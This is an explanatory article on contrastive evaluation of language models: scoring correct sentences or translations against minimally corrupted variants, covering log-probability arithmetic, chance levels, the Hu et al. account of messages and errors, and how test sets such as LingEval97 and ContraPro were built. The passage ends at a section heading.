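# Contrastive evaluation of language models: scoring correct text against corrupted variants

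## What contrastive evaluation measures

Contrastive evaluation tests a language model by comparing the probability it gives to a correct text with the probability it gives to a copy containing one deliberate error. A standard illustration, from Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, is the pair "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model passes if it gives "The cats sleep" the higher probability. It does not have to state the rule or write anything of its own. Over thousands of such pairs, the share of passes indicates how reliably the model gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

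The correct variant is the text that is right in the respect being tested, and the corrupted variant is the altered copy. Two variants that differ in only one respect form a minimal pair.

The comparison is necessary because a language model gives some probability to every string, including strings that no competent writer would produce. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that this is also desirable, since a useful system has to cope with ungrammatical input. A tester therefore checks whether the model makes an error less probable than the correct text, rather than whether it rules the error out.

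### From tokens to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model may treat "sleeps" as a single token, while another splits it into "sleep" and "s". At each step, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it.

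$$P(t_1 \dots t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

For a text of several hundred tokens the product is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so testers take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. The result is the log-probability of the text:

$$\log P(t_1 \dots t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a text, "cats" 0.002 after "The", and "sleep" 0.01 after "The cats". The probability of "The cats sleep" is their product, one in a million. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities are about −3.0, −6.2 and −4.6, which add up to −13.8. If the model gives "sleeps" a probability of 0.0005 after "The cats", the last term becomes −7.6 and the total −16.8. The model passes because the correct variant has the higher total, the one closer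 to zero. A difference of 3.0 means that the correct variant is twenty times as probable as the corrupted one. The difference comes entirely from the last word, since "The cats" contributes the same amount to both totals.

When whole sentences are compared, the words after the error also affect the result. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, a set of English grammar pairs, give the example "The cats are numerous". Because "numerous" is much more likely after "are" than after "is", a model could give "is" the higher probability directly after "The cats" and still rate the whole correct sentence above the corrupted one. Some researchers avoid this by comparing only the probabilities of the two verb forms, given the words before them. Warstadt and colleagues tried both methods where their data allowed it and found broadly similar results overall, though Transformer-XL, a model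 of that time, did much worse on agreement when they scored the full sentence. Scoring the full sentence has become the usual choice, and it is the main method in *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026).

The same arithmetic works for a translation model, which predicts the tokens of a translation given the source sentence. The tester scores two translations of the same source sentence. Many testers then divide each translation's total log-probability by its number of tokens, because each additional token lowers the total.

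### Accuracy and the level of chance

Contrastive accuracy is the share of items on which the model scores the correct variant above every corrupted one. For $N$ items, with $c_i$ the correct variant of item $i$ and $w_{ij}$ its corrupted variants,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\log P(c_i) > \max_j \log P(w_{ij})\big]$$

where the term in brackets counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. A correct variant that wins by a factor of twenty adds as much to the total as one that wins by a hair. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, therefore have a second measure beside accuracy, the average difference in log-probability between the two variants, which they treat as the model's certainty.

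An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, the score expected from random guessing. With $k$ corrupted variants per item, chance is $1/(k+1)$, so it is 50% with one variant and 25% with three. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) compares one true sentence with three false ones, and the best model tested on Wikipedia passages reached 58%, more than twice the chance level. On a test with two options, 58% would be hard to tell from random guessing unless the test were large.

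The number of corrupted variants can also vary within one test. *Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Sense Embeddings* (Rios, Mascarell and Sennrich, 2017) uses an average of 3.5 corrupted variants per item for German–English and 2.2 for German–French. The baseline systems scored 71% and 70% respectively, but random guessing would score over 22% on the first set and over 31% on the second, so the German–English system was further above chance.

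The top of the scale also needs checking, because people do not score 100%. Warstadt and colleagues gave people and models the same choice between two sentences. Individual English speakers agreed with the intended answer 88.6% of the time, and the majority verdict of twenty people agreed with it 96.4% of the time. Carelessness and doubtful items presumably each explain some of the shortfall. A model that scores 89% on that test is about level with a single person, so the missing 11 points are not a good measure of what it has failed to learn.

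### Forced choice

Contrastive evaluation is a forced choice in which the model can only rank the options that the tester supplies. When a model generates text, it computes probabilities for the next token, a program selects one token, and the next prediction depends on the text including that token. When a tester scores a text, all the tokens are fixed in advance, and the model only assigns a probability to each. If the text begins "The cats sleeps", for example, the model predicts the following tokens from a verb form that it might never have produced itself.

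A pass therefore doesn't show how probable any third text is. In the invented example, the correct variant had a probability of one in a million. "The cats are asleep" might be far more probable than either option, and the test would not show it. Müller, Rios and colleagues (2018) write in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* that the method tests whether a model can discriminate between given translations, and that the only conclusion it permits is that one is more probable than the other. Experiments are needed to find out how often a model's ranking of the variants disagrees with the text it generates.

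Researchers restrict the model to fixed options because this gives them control over the test. A model that writes freely may avoid the construction under test, or make some other mistake that makes the result harder to judge. Rios and colleagues note that automatic marking of free output penalizes a translation system for using a good synonym of the expected word. Muhlgay and colleagues add that testing only what a model generates covers mostly common facts and few rare ones. With fixed options, the tester decides what comes up, every model faces the same items, and marking only requires comparing two numbers. The tester does need access to the model's probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not show.

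### Where the method came from

Jumelet and colleagues credit the approach to *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). LSTMs are a type of recurrent neural network, the usual architecture for language models before the transformer. Linzen and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia, stopped before a present-tense verb, and compared the probabilities of its singular and plural forms. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a model passes if "are" is more probable than "is" after "cabinet". This is difficult because "cabinet" is a singular noun between the plural subject and its verb, which linguists call an attractor.

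The language model tested by Linzen and colleagues chose the wrong verb form in 6.78% of cases. A network that received only the nouns of each sentence, but was explicitly trained to choose singular or plural, erred in at most 4.5%. Most sentences are easy because the subject is close to its verb. On the hardest sentences, which have several attractors (nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number), the language model scored below chance. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so a lower score suggests that the wrong nouns systematically influenced its choices. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict words was not enough to learn agreement, and that models would need direct grammatical training.

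That conclusion has not held up. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reviews work by Gulordava and colleagues, who had shown by 2018 that LSTMs trained only to predict the next word were highly accurate on agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. On the English agreement pairs of Jumelet and colleagues, the largest model they tested from each family scored between 96.0% and 99.5%. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles, reports median scores above 85% for every kind of agreement in BLiMP, but below 75% for several phenomena where grammar depends on meaning, such as the use of quantifiers.

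Sennrich applied the method to machine translation, noting that researchers had already used something similar on language models, in a 2015 paper by Sennrich and Haddow and in the work on agreement. Sennrich did this because the existing measure, BLEU, could not settle a dispute over whether translation systems that write one character at a time produce grammatical sentences. Some researchers had argued that they do, because their BLEU scores on long sentences were about as high as those of systems that write in larger pieces. But BLEU is based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. A wrong verb ending changes only a few of those sequences, and so does a missing "not", even though it reverses the meaning.

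Contrastive evaluation can reveal differences in grammar that BLEU averages out. Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, compared three English–German systems, one that generated word pieces and two that generated characters. Their BLEU scores on one news test were 26.7, 26.0 and 26.2, respectively. On minimal pairs in which subject and verb were adjacent, their accuracies were also close, at 95.2%, 94.0% and 94.5%. When more than fifteen words separated subject and verb, their accuracies were 90.7%, 85.2% and 82.3%. The character-based systems were better at copying unfamiliar names.

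Contrastive test sets use either found text, which was written for another purpose, or sentences composed for the test. Sennrich's LingEval97 pairs come from news sentences and their human translations, with errors inserted by rule. Other found text has come from Wikipedia articles and film subtitles. Warstadt and colleagues instead composed sentences from templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Templates allow tight control and can produce constructions that are hard to collect from a corpus, but they also produce odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Found text keeps the length and untidiness of real writing, which creates many more ways for a pair to be flawed.

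### From verb endings to facts

Contrastive evaluations still most often test grammar. BLiMP alone covers 67 types of contrast, including which verbs can take an object ("Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" against "Rose wasn't boasting Mark"). Later evaluations of other phenomena differ in what makes the corrupted variant wrong, and therefore in what the model must be given along with it.

The corrupted variants in the word-sense test of Rios and colleagues are wrong only as translations, unlike "The cats sleeps", which is wrong on its own. For example, the German word "Schlange" can mean a queue or a snake, and a sentence about a traveller with a passport who "got in the line" has corrupted variants in which the traveller got in the snake or the serpent. These variants are odd but grammatical English, so the model has to use the German sentence to rule them out.

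Even the source sentence may not determine which pronoun is correct in a translation. Müller and colleagues drew 12,000 items from film subtitles in which English "it" becomes German "er", "sie" or "es", depending on the gender of the noun it stands for. "It could get tangled in your hair" takes "sie" if the previous sentence mentioned a bat, because the German word for bat is feminine. All three versions are grammatical German, so a system that translates one sentence at a time has no sound basis for choosing. Müller and colleagues built the set to measure this weakness. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) still uses this set and a French counterpart.

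The correctness of a factual statement depends on something outside language. Muhlgay and colleagues gave a model the opening of a document and scored four continuations, the original and three false ones. In one example, a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, and a false variant changes the year to 1987. The error doesn't affect the grammar or style, so a preference for 1985 should come from what the model has learned about the man or from hints earlier in the document.

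Anyone who builds or interprets a contrastive evaluation has to decide how similar two variants must be before a difference in their probabilities counts as evidence about one property. Rules can usually produce grammatical errors, but a rule that changes a date or a name may leave a sentence that is still true, so false statements may need a language model to write them. Any method of making corrupted variants may leave an artefact, a cue that lets a model pick the correct variant without the ability being tested. Evaluators also have to choose whether to correct the summed log-probabilities for length and rare words, and whether it would be better to ask the model which variant is right. The number and mix of items matter too, because a single average can hide how a model does on a phenomenon that occurs in only a few dozen items. It is a separate question whether a model that ranks the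 correct variant first will also write it, and how much can be concluded from the score.

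## Why a close pair can isolate one property

A model's probability for a sentence depends on much besides grammar. "He went to the store" is rightly more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", because people write about someone they can call "he" far more often than about someone named Cordelia. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which English speakers accept as grammatical although it was very unlikely to appear in any text. A tester therefore needs a reason to think that the gap in probability between two variants comes from the error and not from what the sentences are about. Hu and colleagues give one, using a small mathematical model of how sentences come to be written.

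### Messages and errors

In this model a writer has a message to express, and either puts it into words correctly or makes an error. The probability of a string $s$ is the sum over all the ways in which a writer could have arrived at it:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\ \sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

$P(m)$ is the probability that a writer wants to express the message $m$. The variable $g$ is 1 if the writer follows the rules and 0 if not, and $P(s \mid m, g)$ is the probability that the writer then produces the string $s$.

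Hu and colleagues then simplify by assuming that each message has exactly one correct wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as two messages. They also assume that writers make errors at a small rate $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the same for every message. A writer who errs makes one of $K$ equally likely errors, then makes another with probability $\varepsilon$.

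Take a correct variant $c$ that expresses the message $m$. Almost all of its probability comes from writers who meant $m$ and made no error:

$$P(c) \approx (1-\varepsilon)\,P(m)$$

The corrupted variant $w$ is one error away from $c$, and no message has $w$ as its correct wording. To produce it, a writer has to mean $m$, make an error, make this one out of the $K$ available, and then stop:

$$P(w) \approx P(m)\cdot \varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{K}\cdot(1-\varepsilon)$$

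Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{P(c)}{P(w)} \approx \frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

With an error rate of 0.01 and 20 possible errors, the correct variant is 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 times as probable as the corrupted one, a difference of 7.6 in natural logarithms. The probability of the message cancels in this ratio, so the ratio is the same for a likely message, such as a remark about the weather, as for an unlikely one, such as a remark about colorless green ideas.

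The equations describe people writing, but they also apply to a language model to the extent that it has learned the distribution of human text. A better model should have a lower $\varepsilon$, and so a wider gap between the two variants.

Real gaps can be much smaller than 2,000, because errors are not equally likely. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) gives GPT-2 probabilities that make "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" only about 3.25 times as probable as "The key to the cabinets are rusty". One likely reason is that writers often make the verb agree with the nearest noun, so this error has a far larger share of the total than $1/K$.

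### When a likelier message wins

The cancellation works only if both variants go back to the same message. Otherwise the difference in log-probability has two parts:

$$\log P(c) - \log P(w) \approx \big[\log P(m_c) - \log P(m_w)\big] + \log\frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

The message $m_w$ is the one the corrupted variant most plausibly fails to express. If $m_w$ is much more likely than $m_c$, the term in square brackets is negative and can outweigh the rest.

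Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings formed by choosing "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". The two strings differ by a single letter, but someone who writes "The moon emerge" probably meant "The moon emerges", and people write about one moon much more often than about several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the message about one moon is 10,000 times as likely as the message about several. If the error divides the corrupted variant's probability by 2,000, that variant is still five times as probable as the correct one. The model then fails the item even though it penalizes the error as much as before.

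The same thing happens with "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". A model may prefer the ungrammatical sentence simply because the name Cordelia is rare. The name's rarity can also help a model pass. If the pair were "He went to the store himself" and "Cordelia went to the store himself", a model could prefer the grammatical sentence for the same reason, even if it had not learned how reflexive pronouns work.

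Counting edits is therefore not enough to make a pair minimal. Hu and colleagues require the corrupted variant to be one error away from the correct variant and probably a failed attempt at the same message. But they count seven minimal pairs among the moon strings by the number of edits alone. This includes "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", where GPT-2 ranks the incorrect string higher. "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge" meet both requirements. The plural sentence is harder to pair, since "The moons emerges" is also one letter away from the likelier "The moon emerges" and could be a failed attempt at that instead. Context would help, which is one advantage of scoring found text with its surroundings. In an article about Jupiter, for example, the preceding sentences make a message about several moons ordinary.

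### Testing the account on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the model and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They scored the English pairs with GPT-2, a 2019 model, and Llama-3-70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters. For the Chinese pairs, they used a GPT-2 trained on Chinese text and a Chinese version of Llama-3-8B.

If a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, the two log-probabilities in a pair should rise and fall together, because both contain $\log P(m)$. If it depended on grammar alone, all ungrammatical sentences would have about the same near-zero probability. Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two log-probabilities in both languages. The correlation weakened as the two variants grew less alike in meaning, measured by the distance between their embeddings,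 which are lists of numbers that a separate model uses to represent meaning. The account predicts both results, but they are weak support for it, because two sentences that differ in only one word would have similar probabilities on almost any theory, and pairs that are further apart in meaning usually share fewer words.

The prediction about human judgement is more demanding. People rate a sentence lower if it contains an error or expresses something odd. Within a close pair, the oddness should cancel out of the ratings just as it cancels out of the probabilities, so pairs with a large gap in ratings should also have a large gap in log-probability. Hu and colleagues used existing seven-point ratings of sentences that people had judged one at a time. The English sentences came from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and the Chinese ones from a syntax textbook. Some of the English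 pairs were not close, such as one that matched a sentence about falling apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues removed the quarter of pairs with the most differences in wording. Among the remaining pairs, the gaps in ratings and in log-probability were correlated in both languages.

That correlation should also weaken as the variants differ more in meaning. It did in English, but not clearly in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in closeness, that the embedding model for Chinese may have been worse, or that Chinese speakers' judgements reflect somewhat different things. The small size of the Chinese set may be enough to explain the result. Dividing its 213 pairs into ten groups by closeness leaves at most 21 in each, too few for a stable correlation.

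The remaining prediction concerns sentences that a tester pools and scores one at a time. Hu and colleagues expected probability to separate the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones poorly. They measured separation with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple meaning here. Draw one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence at random from the pool. The AUC is the probability that the grammatical one has the higher score:

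$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\text{score}(g) > \text{score}(u)\big)$$

An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means that every grammatical sentence scores above every ungrammatical one. On five English collections, the AUC never exceeded 0.75 for the raw log-probability or any of four adjusted versions of it. The two best scores were the average log-probability per token and SLOR, which corrects for word frequency and length. Yet the same models ranked about 80% of the minimal pairs correctly.

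Variation between messages explains the gap between these results. Suppose every pair has a margin of 7.6 and the log-probabilities of the messages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, another invented number. Within a pair, the message's contribution cancels, so the correct variant always scores higher. If a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence are instead drawn at random from the pool, the grammatical one keeps its average advantage of 7.6, but the difference between two unrelated messages has a standard deviation of about 14. The grammatical sentence then scores higher only about 70% of the time, an AUC of 0.70, even though each error lowers a sentence's probability by a factor of 2,000.

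### The demand for a threshold

Critics of the method take the poor separation as evidence against the models. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) responded to a paper in which Hu, Mahowald and others had reported near-perfect scores on minimal pairs and concluded that models generalize about grammar as people do. They object that whether a sentence breaks a rule doesn't depend on comparing it with another. People can judge one sentence by itself, so if a model's probabilities reflect knowledge of grammar, some threshold should separate the good sentences from the bad. In the earlier paper's own data, the best possible threshold classified 60% and 58% of sentences correctly for two versions of GPT-3. The same models had scored 59% and 56% when researchers asked them directly whether sentences were correct, a test the earlier paper had criticized as unfair.

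Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold should exist, even for a model with a perfect command of grammar, because probability also has to reflect the message. Sentence length alone shows this. A model gives "The cats sleeps" some probability above zero. Grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, and their probabilities shrink towards zero with length, so infinitely many of them are less probable than "The cats sleeps". A threshold on raw probability that excluded this error would therefore exclude nearly the whole language. Length corrections help a little, as the AUC figures show, but they don't correct for differences in subject matter.

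This reply seems to me to settle the narrow point: the absence of a threshold is not evidence that a model lacks grammar.

Work on the insides of models suggests that they can tell good sentences from bad ones singly by means other than probability. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell 50,000 English sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words at random. On Dutch minimal pairs, the probabilities of the model Gemma-2-9B ranked 86% of the pairs correctly but separated the pooled sentences with an AUC of only 0.63. The probe, trained only on English, ranked 84% of the pairs correctly and reached 0.73 on the pooled sentences. It did worse than probability at telling plausible events from implausible ones, as one would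 hope of a grammar detector.

Such a probe appears to pick up more than probability. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested this on 25 models by training probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the probes tracked probability, this training should have greatly reduced their accuracy, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. Even so, a fixed threshold on the probe's score generally did worse than comparing the probabilities of a pair, so the pair remains the better tool for testing.

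Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, raise a different objection, which also applies to pairs. They started from 50 ordinary sentences, such as one in which John craves a glass of cold water, and changed the ending in several ways. "Water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is strange but possible, and "cold laptops" makes no sense. They argue that if probability were a marker of grammar, the ungrammatical ending should lower it the most. In all eight models, endings like "cold laptops" lowered it more than the ungrammatical ones did. Endings like "cold tears" lowered it about as much as the ungrammatical ones in seven models, and more in the eighth.

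Hu and colleagues' account gives no reason to expect the ungrammatical ending to stand out. "Water cold" keeps the message but adds an error, which lowers the probability by a factor of about $K/\varepsilon$. "Cold laptops" is grammatical but changes the message, and there is no limit to how unlikely a message can be. If people write about craving a glass of laptops less than one two-thousandth as often as about craving a glass of water, the nonsense will lower the probability more than the error does. Leivada and colleagues are still right that a drop in probability does not show what caused it. The tester can know the cause only by controlling what changed.

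### Choosing the edit

The edit should leave the message nearly unchanged. To check a pair, a tester can read only the corrupted variant and write down what its author most likely meant to write. The pair is sound if the result is the correct variant. A tester would probably correct "The moon emerge" to "The moon emerges", so if the pair's correct variant is "The moons emerge", the score will partly measure which of the two subjects is more common. For thousands of pairs, the tester can read a sample and use edit distance or embeddings to find the worst of the rest, as Hu and colleagues did.

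Some tests cannot follow the rule, because the change of meaning is the thing they test. Removing "not" from a sentence, or changing the date in a factual statement, produces a second well-formed sentence with a message of its own. Neither variant contains a grammatical error, so the factor $K/\varepsilon$ drops out and only the messages remain:

$$\frac{P(c)}{P(w)} \approx \frac{P(m_c)}{P(m_w)}$$

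The test measures which of two texts the model predicts is more likely to be written. Truth affects that likelihood because people generally state a fact correctly more often than they get it wrong. Familiar wording and fit with the topic also affect it, and they can make the false text more likely than the true one.

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared sentences about possible and impossible events in English and Mandarin, using base models of the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 generation. The models could usually tell the two apart when the possible event was also typical, such as a doctor discovering a cure. Michaelov and colleagues then made the possible event unusual and put a word related to the topic in the impossible one. For example, "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" is odd but possible, while replacing "explorer" with "brake"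 makes the sentence impossible, even though brakes are more closely related to cars. Every model scored at or below chance on these pairs. No model in a family ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters scored above chance on them at any point in training.

When an edit has to change the meaning, a tester can match the altered words for frequency and for how closely they relate to the rest of the text, since Michaelov and colleagues found that each of these affected the results independently. The tester can also run the edit in both directions. If half the items lose a "not" and the other half gain one, a model that merely favors affirmative sentences will score about 50% instead of passing.

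The third is to give the model context that determines the message. In translation, the source sentence does this, because someone translating a sentence that contains "not" is very unlikely to mean the version without it. For a factual statement, the preceding text can do this if it contains the fact. If it does not, the model may fail because it never learned the fact or because the false version was the more natural thing to write.

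## Making corrupted variants by rule

If a tester can state an edit as a rule, a program can apply it to thousands of existing sentences. For example, a rule for corrupting subject-verb agreement in English news text is to switch a present-tense verb between singular and plural, so "The price of the tickets has risen" becomes "The price of the tickets have risen". Building a test set from this rule takes five steps.

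1. Choose an error that a rule can produce and that someone might really make. Writers do slip here, because "tickets" stands next to the verb.
2. Find the sentences in which the error is possible. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, picks out the subject and its verb. "The price rose" is no use, since "rose" has the same form in the singular and the plural.
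3. Make the smallest edit that produces the error. Only "has" changes.
4. Record anything that might later explain why a model passes or fails, such as the distance between "price" and "has" (four words) and how often "price" occurs in the model's training data.
5. Discard doubtful cases. "The team has won" is one, because many British writers would accept "The team have won".

It is better to discard a sentence if its corrupted variant might still be correct. Losing a sentence matters little when the source text is large, but a variant that is actually correct harms the evaluation, because a model that rightly accepts it may fail the item.

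### Eight kinds of error in German

Sennrich built LingEval97 from the 2009 to 2016 English–German test sets of WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems. These sets contain 22,191 news sentences with human translations. Most translations can be corrupted with several different errors, so LingEval97 has 97,408 pairs. Sennrich mostly chose errors that translation systems of the time often made. The documentation lists eight kinds of error.

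| Error | Rule | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase agreement | Change the gender of a singular definite article | "des amerikanischen Kongresses" → "der amerikanischen Kongresses" (of the American Congress) | 21,813 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Change the number of the verb | "der Plan … wird" → "der Plan … werden" (the plan will) | 35,105 |
| Subject adequacy | Make the same change where the subject is "sie" | "sie schläft" → "sie schlafen" (she sleeps → they sleep) | 2,520 |
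| Auxiliary | Swap "haben" (have) and "sein" (be) | "er ist gegangen" → "er hat gegangen" (he has gone) | 4,950 |
| Separable verb particle | Use a particle that never occurs with the verb in the training data | "er ruht sich aus" → "er ruht sich an" (he is resting) | 2,450 |
| Polarity | Add or remove a negation | "unsicher" → "sicher" (uncertain → certain) | 26,803 |
| Compound | Swap the first two parts of a long compound absent from the training data | "Haustürschlüssel" → "Türhausschlüssel" (front-door key) | 277 |
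| Transliteration | Swap two neighbouring letters in a name absent from the training data | "Ensigns" → "Enisgns" | 3,490 |

The examples for subject adequacy, auxiliaries and compounds are illustrations and do not come from the set.

To make these edits, Sennrich's program has to identify the subject of a sentence and find other forms of a word. It gets the sentence structure from ParZu, a German parser, and the word forms from a finite-state morphology. This is a program that analyses a word form into its case, gender, number and so on, and can also produce the word form from that analysis. Counts from the training corpus show which particles never occur with a given verb, which names are new, and between which kinds of words "nicht" (not) usually stands.

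In one entry, the English sentence reports that the Prague stock market fell by the end of trading, and the human translation is "Die Prager Börse stürzt gegen Geschäftsschluss ins Minus". One corrupted variant begins with "Der" instead of "Die", another has the plural "stürzen" instead of "stürzt", and a third inserts "nicht", so that the market doesn't fall. The entry also records that the article is two words from its noun and the noun is one word from its verb. For the verb error, it lists a frequency of 286, the lower of the two words' counts in the training data.

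The wrong article in this example is hard to detect because "der Prager Börse" is a correct German phrase in the dative or genitive. The article is wrong here only because the phrase is the subject, so a model that only checks whether neighbouring words fit together would miss the error.

Sennrich preferred to have fewer pairs rather than include doubtful ones. The program changes the gender of an article only where case and number are unambiguous. An accidental case error would make the item too easy, because a model could spot it more readily from the surrounding words.

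Verb agreement needs less caution. If ParZu mistakes another noun for the subject, the entry will record the wrong distance between subject and verb, but changing the verb's number will still make the sentence ungrammatical. This is a good reason to choose edits that don't depend on a perfect analysis, since a parser that is right 90% of the time can then produce a test set in which far more than 90% of the pairs are sound.

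The exception is "sie", which means both "she" and "they". Changing "sie schläft" to "sie schlafen" produces a correct German sentence that is wrong only as a translation of "she sleeps". Sennrich therefore put these items into a separate category, subject adequacy, which keeps misreadings of the English pronoun from being counted as errors in German grammar. The three systems that Sennrich trained scored between 87% and 87.2% on these items, compared with 91.2% to 93.4% on the other agreement pairs.

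### What the recorded distances showed

The recorded distances allowed Sennrich to find the weakness described in the opening section. The two character-based translation systems did about as well as the word-piece system when subject and verb were adjacent, but worse when the two were far apart. Two other categories fit this pattern. On separable verb particles, which often stand at the far end of a German clause from their verb, the word-piece system scored 91.1% and the character-based ones 88.0% and 86.7%. The gap was smaller on noun phrase agreement, where the words are close together, at 95.6% against 93.9% for both. The character-based systems did better on unfamiliar names, with 98.6% and 98.3% against 96.1%, and slightly better on inserted negations. Sennrich had suspected that sequence length would be the problem, since fifteen words may be a hundred characters, and a recurrent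 network has to retain whether the subject is singular or plural across all of them.

All three systems were small for their time. The winner of the 2016 competition also produced text in word pieces, but it had more training data and combined several models. It did better than all three on agreement and verb particles, though the character-based systems still beat it on unfamiliar names. Across all errors involving two separate words, the winner scored 98.0% when the words were adjacent and 92.8% when they were more than fifteen words apart.

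Distance still affects much newer models, though less. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation elsewhere in the sentence. Every model was less accurate when the word was farther from the negation, but the effect was weaker in larger models.

### Corrupted variants that stay grammatical

In the pronoun test by Müller and colleagues, a program replaces the German pronoun "er", "sie" or "es" with each of the other two. This edit is trivial, but finding suitable sentences is much harder, because the program has to identify the noun that the English "it" stands for, and that noun is usually in an earlier sentence.

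Müller and colleagues started from OpenSubtitles, a large collection of film subtitles in many languages. They ran a word aligner, which estimates which German word translates which English word, and coreference resolvers, which group the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. They then kept a pair of sentences only if it met four conditions:

- The English sentence contains "it", and the German one contains a third-person singular pronoun.
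- The aligner matches these two pronouns with each other.
- The coreference resolvers link both pronouns to other expressions in the text.
- The nouns at the other end of those links are also translations of each other.

Each of these programs makes mistakes, and requiring them to agree removes many of the sentences that one of them got wrong. It also removes most of the candidates, which was acceptable for Müller and colleagues because they needed only 12,000.

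They also left out "he" and "she". Those words nearly always refer to people, who do not change gender in translation, so a system can learn a fixed equivalent for each.

The documentation of the set, called *ContraPro*, gives an example. The English sentence is advice to play a song when you get near it, and the German translation ends "spielen Sie ihn einfach". The pronoun is "ihn", the object form of "er", because "Song" is masculine in German. The corrupted variant replaces "ihn" with "es", which an English speaker might expect for a thing.

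#### Balancing the pronouns

In the training data for Müller and colleagues' systems, the aligner matched "it" with "es" 255,764 times, with "sie" 64,446 times and with "er" 44,543 times. "Es" accounts for 70% of these matches, although the count includes uses such as "it is raining", where "it" refers to nothing. On a test set with those proportions, a system that always preferred "es" would score 70% without using context. Müller and colleagues drew 4,000 items for each pronoun so that such a system would score 33%.

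They did not balance the distance between the pronoun and its noun. The noun is in the same sentence as the pronoun in 2,400 items, in the sentence before in 7,075, and more than three sentences back in 442. Of those 442 items, 331 have "es" as the correct answer. A system that always preferred "es" would therefore score 27% when the noun is one sentence back and 75% when it is more than three sentences back. A plot of its accuracy against distance would make it seem better at using context that is further away. Anyone who analyzes results on this set by distance should do so separately for each pronoun.

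The imbalance probably comes from the German coreference resolver, which does not handle "es". Müller and colleagues had to rely on the English links alone for those items, so the "es" items passed a looser filter than the others.

#### Changing the possessives too

The corrupted variant has to be grammatical, because otherwise a system could reject it without knowing which noun the pronoun stands for. Suppose the correct variant is "Er hat seinen Wert verloren" (it has lost its value), about the dollar, which is masculine in German. Changing only the pronoun gives "Sie hat seinen Wert verloren", where the possessive no longer matches the pronoun. Müller and colleagues therefore change the possessive as well, which gives "Sie hat ihren Wert verloren", a normal German sentence about something feminine. The two variants differ in two words, but only because the thing under discussion has a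 different gender.

Changing the pronoun tests the use of wider context only if the noun is in another sentence. In the song example, "ein Song" appears earlier in the same German sentence, so that sentence alone is enough to show that "es" is wrong. Müller and colleagues expected systems that translate one sentence at a time to do well on the 2,400 items of this kind, so a tester who wants to measure the use of wider context should leave them out.

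According to the documentation, the download contains only scripts, which fetch the subtitles and attach as many preceding sentences as the tester asks for. The evaluation script assumes by default that lower scores are better, which is right for negative log-probabilities. A tester who supplies ordinary log-probabilities has to switch this setting, or the script will count it as correct when a model ranks the correct variant last.

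#### Word senses

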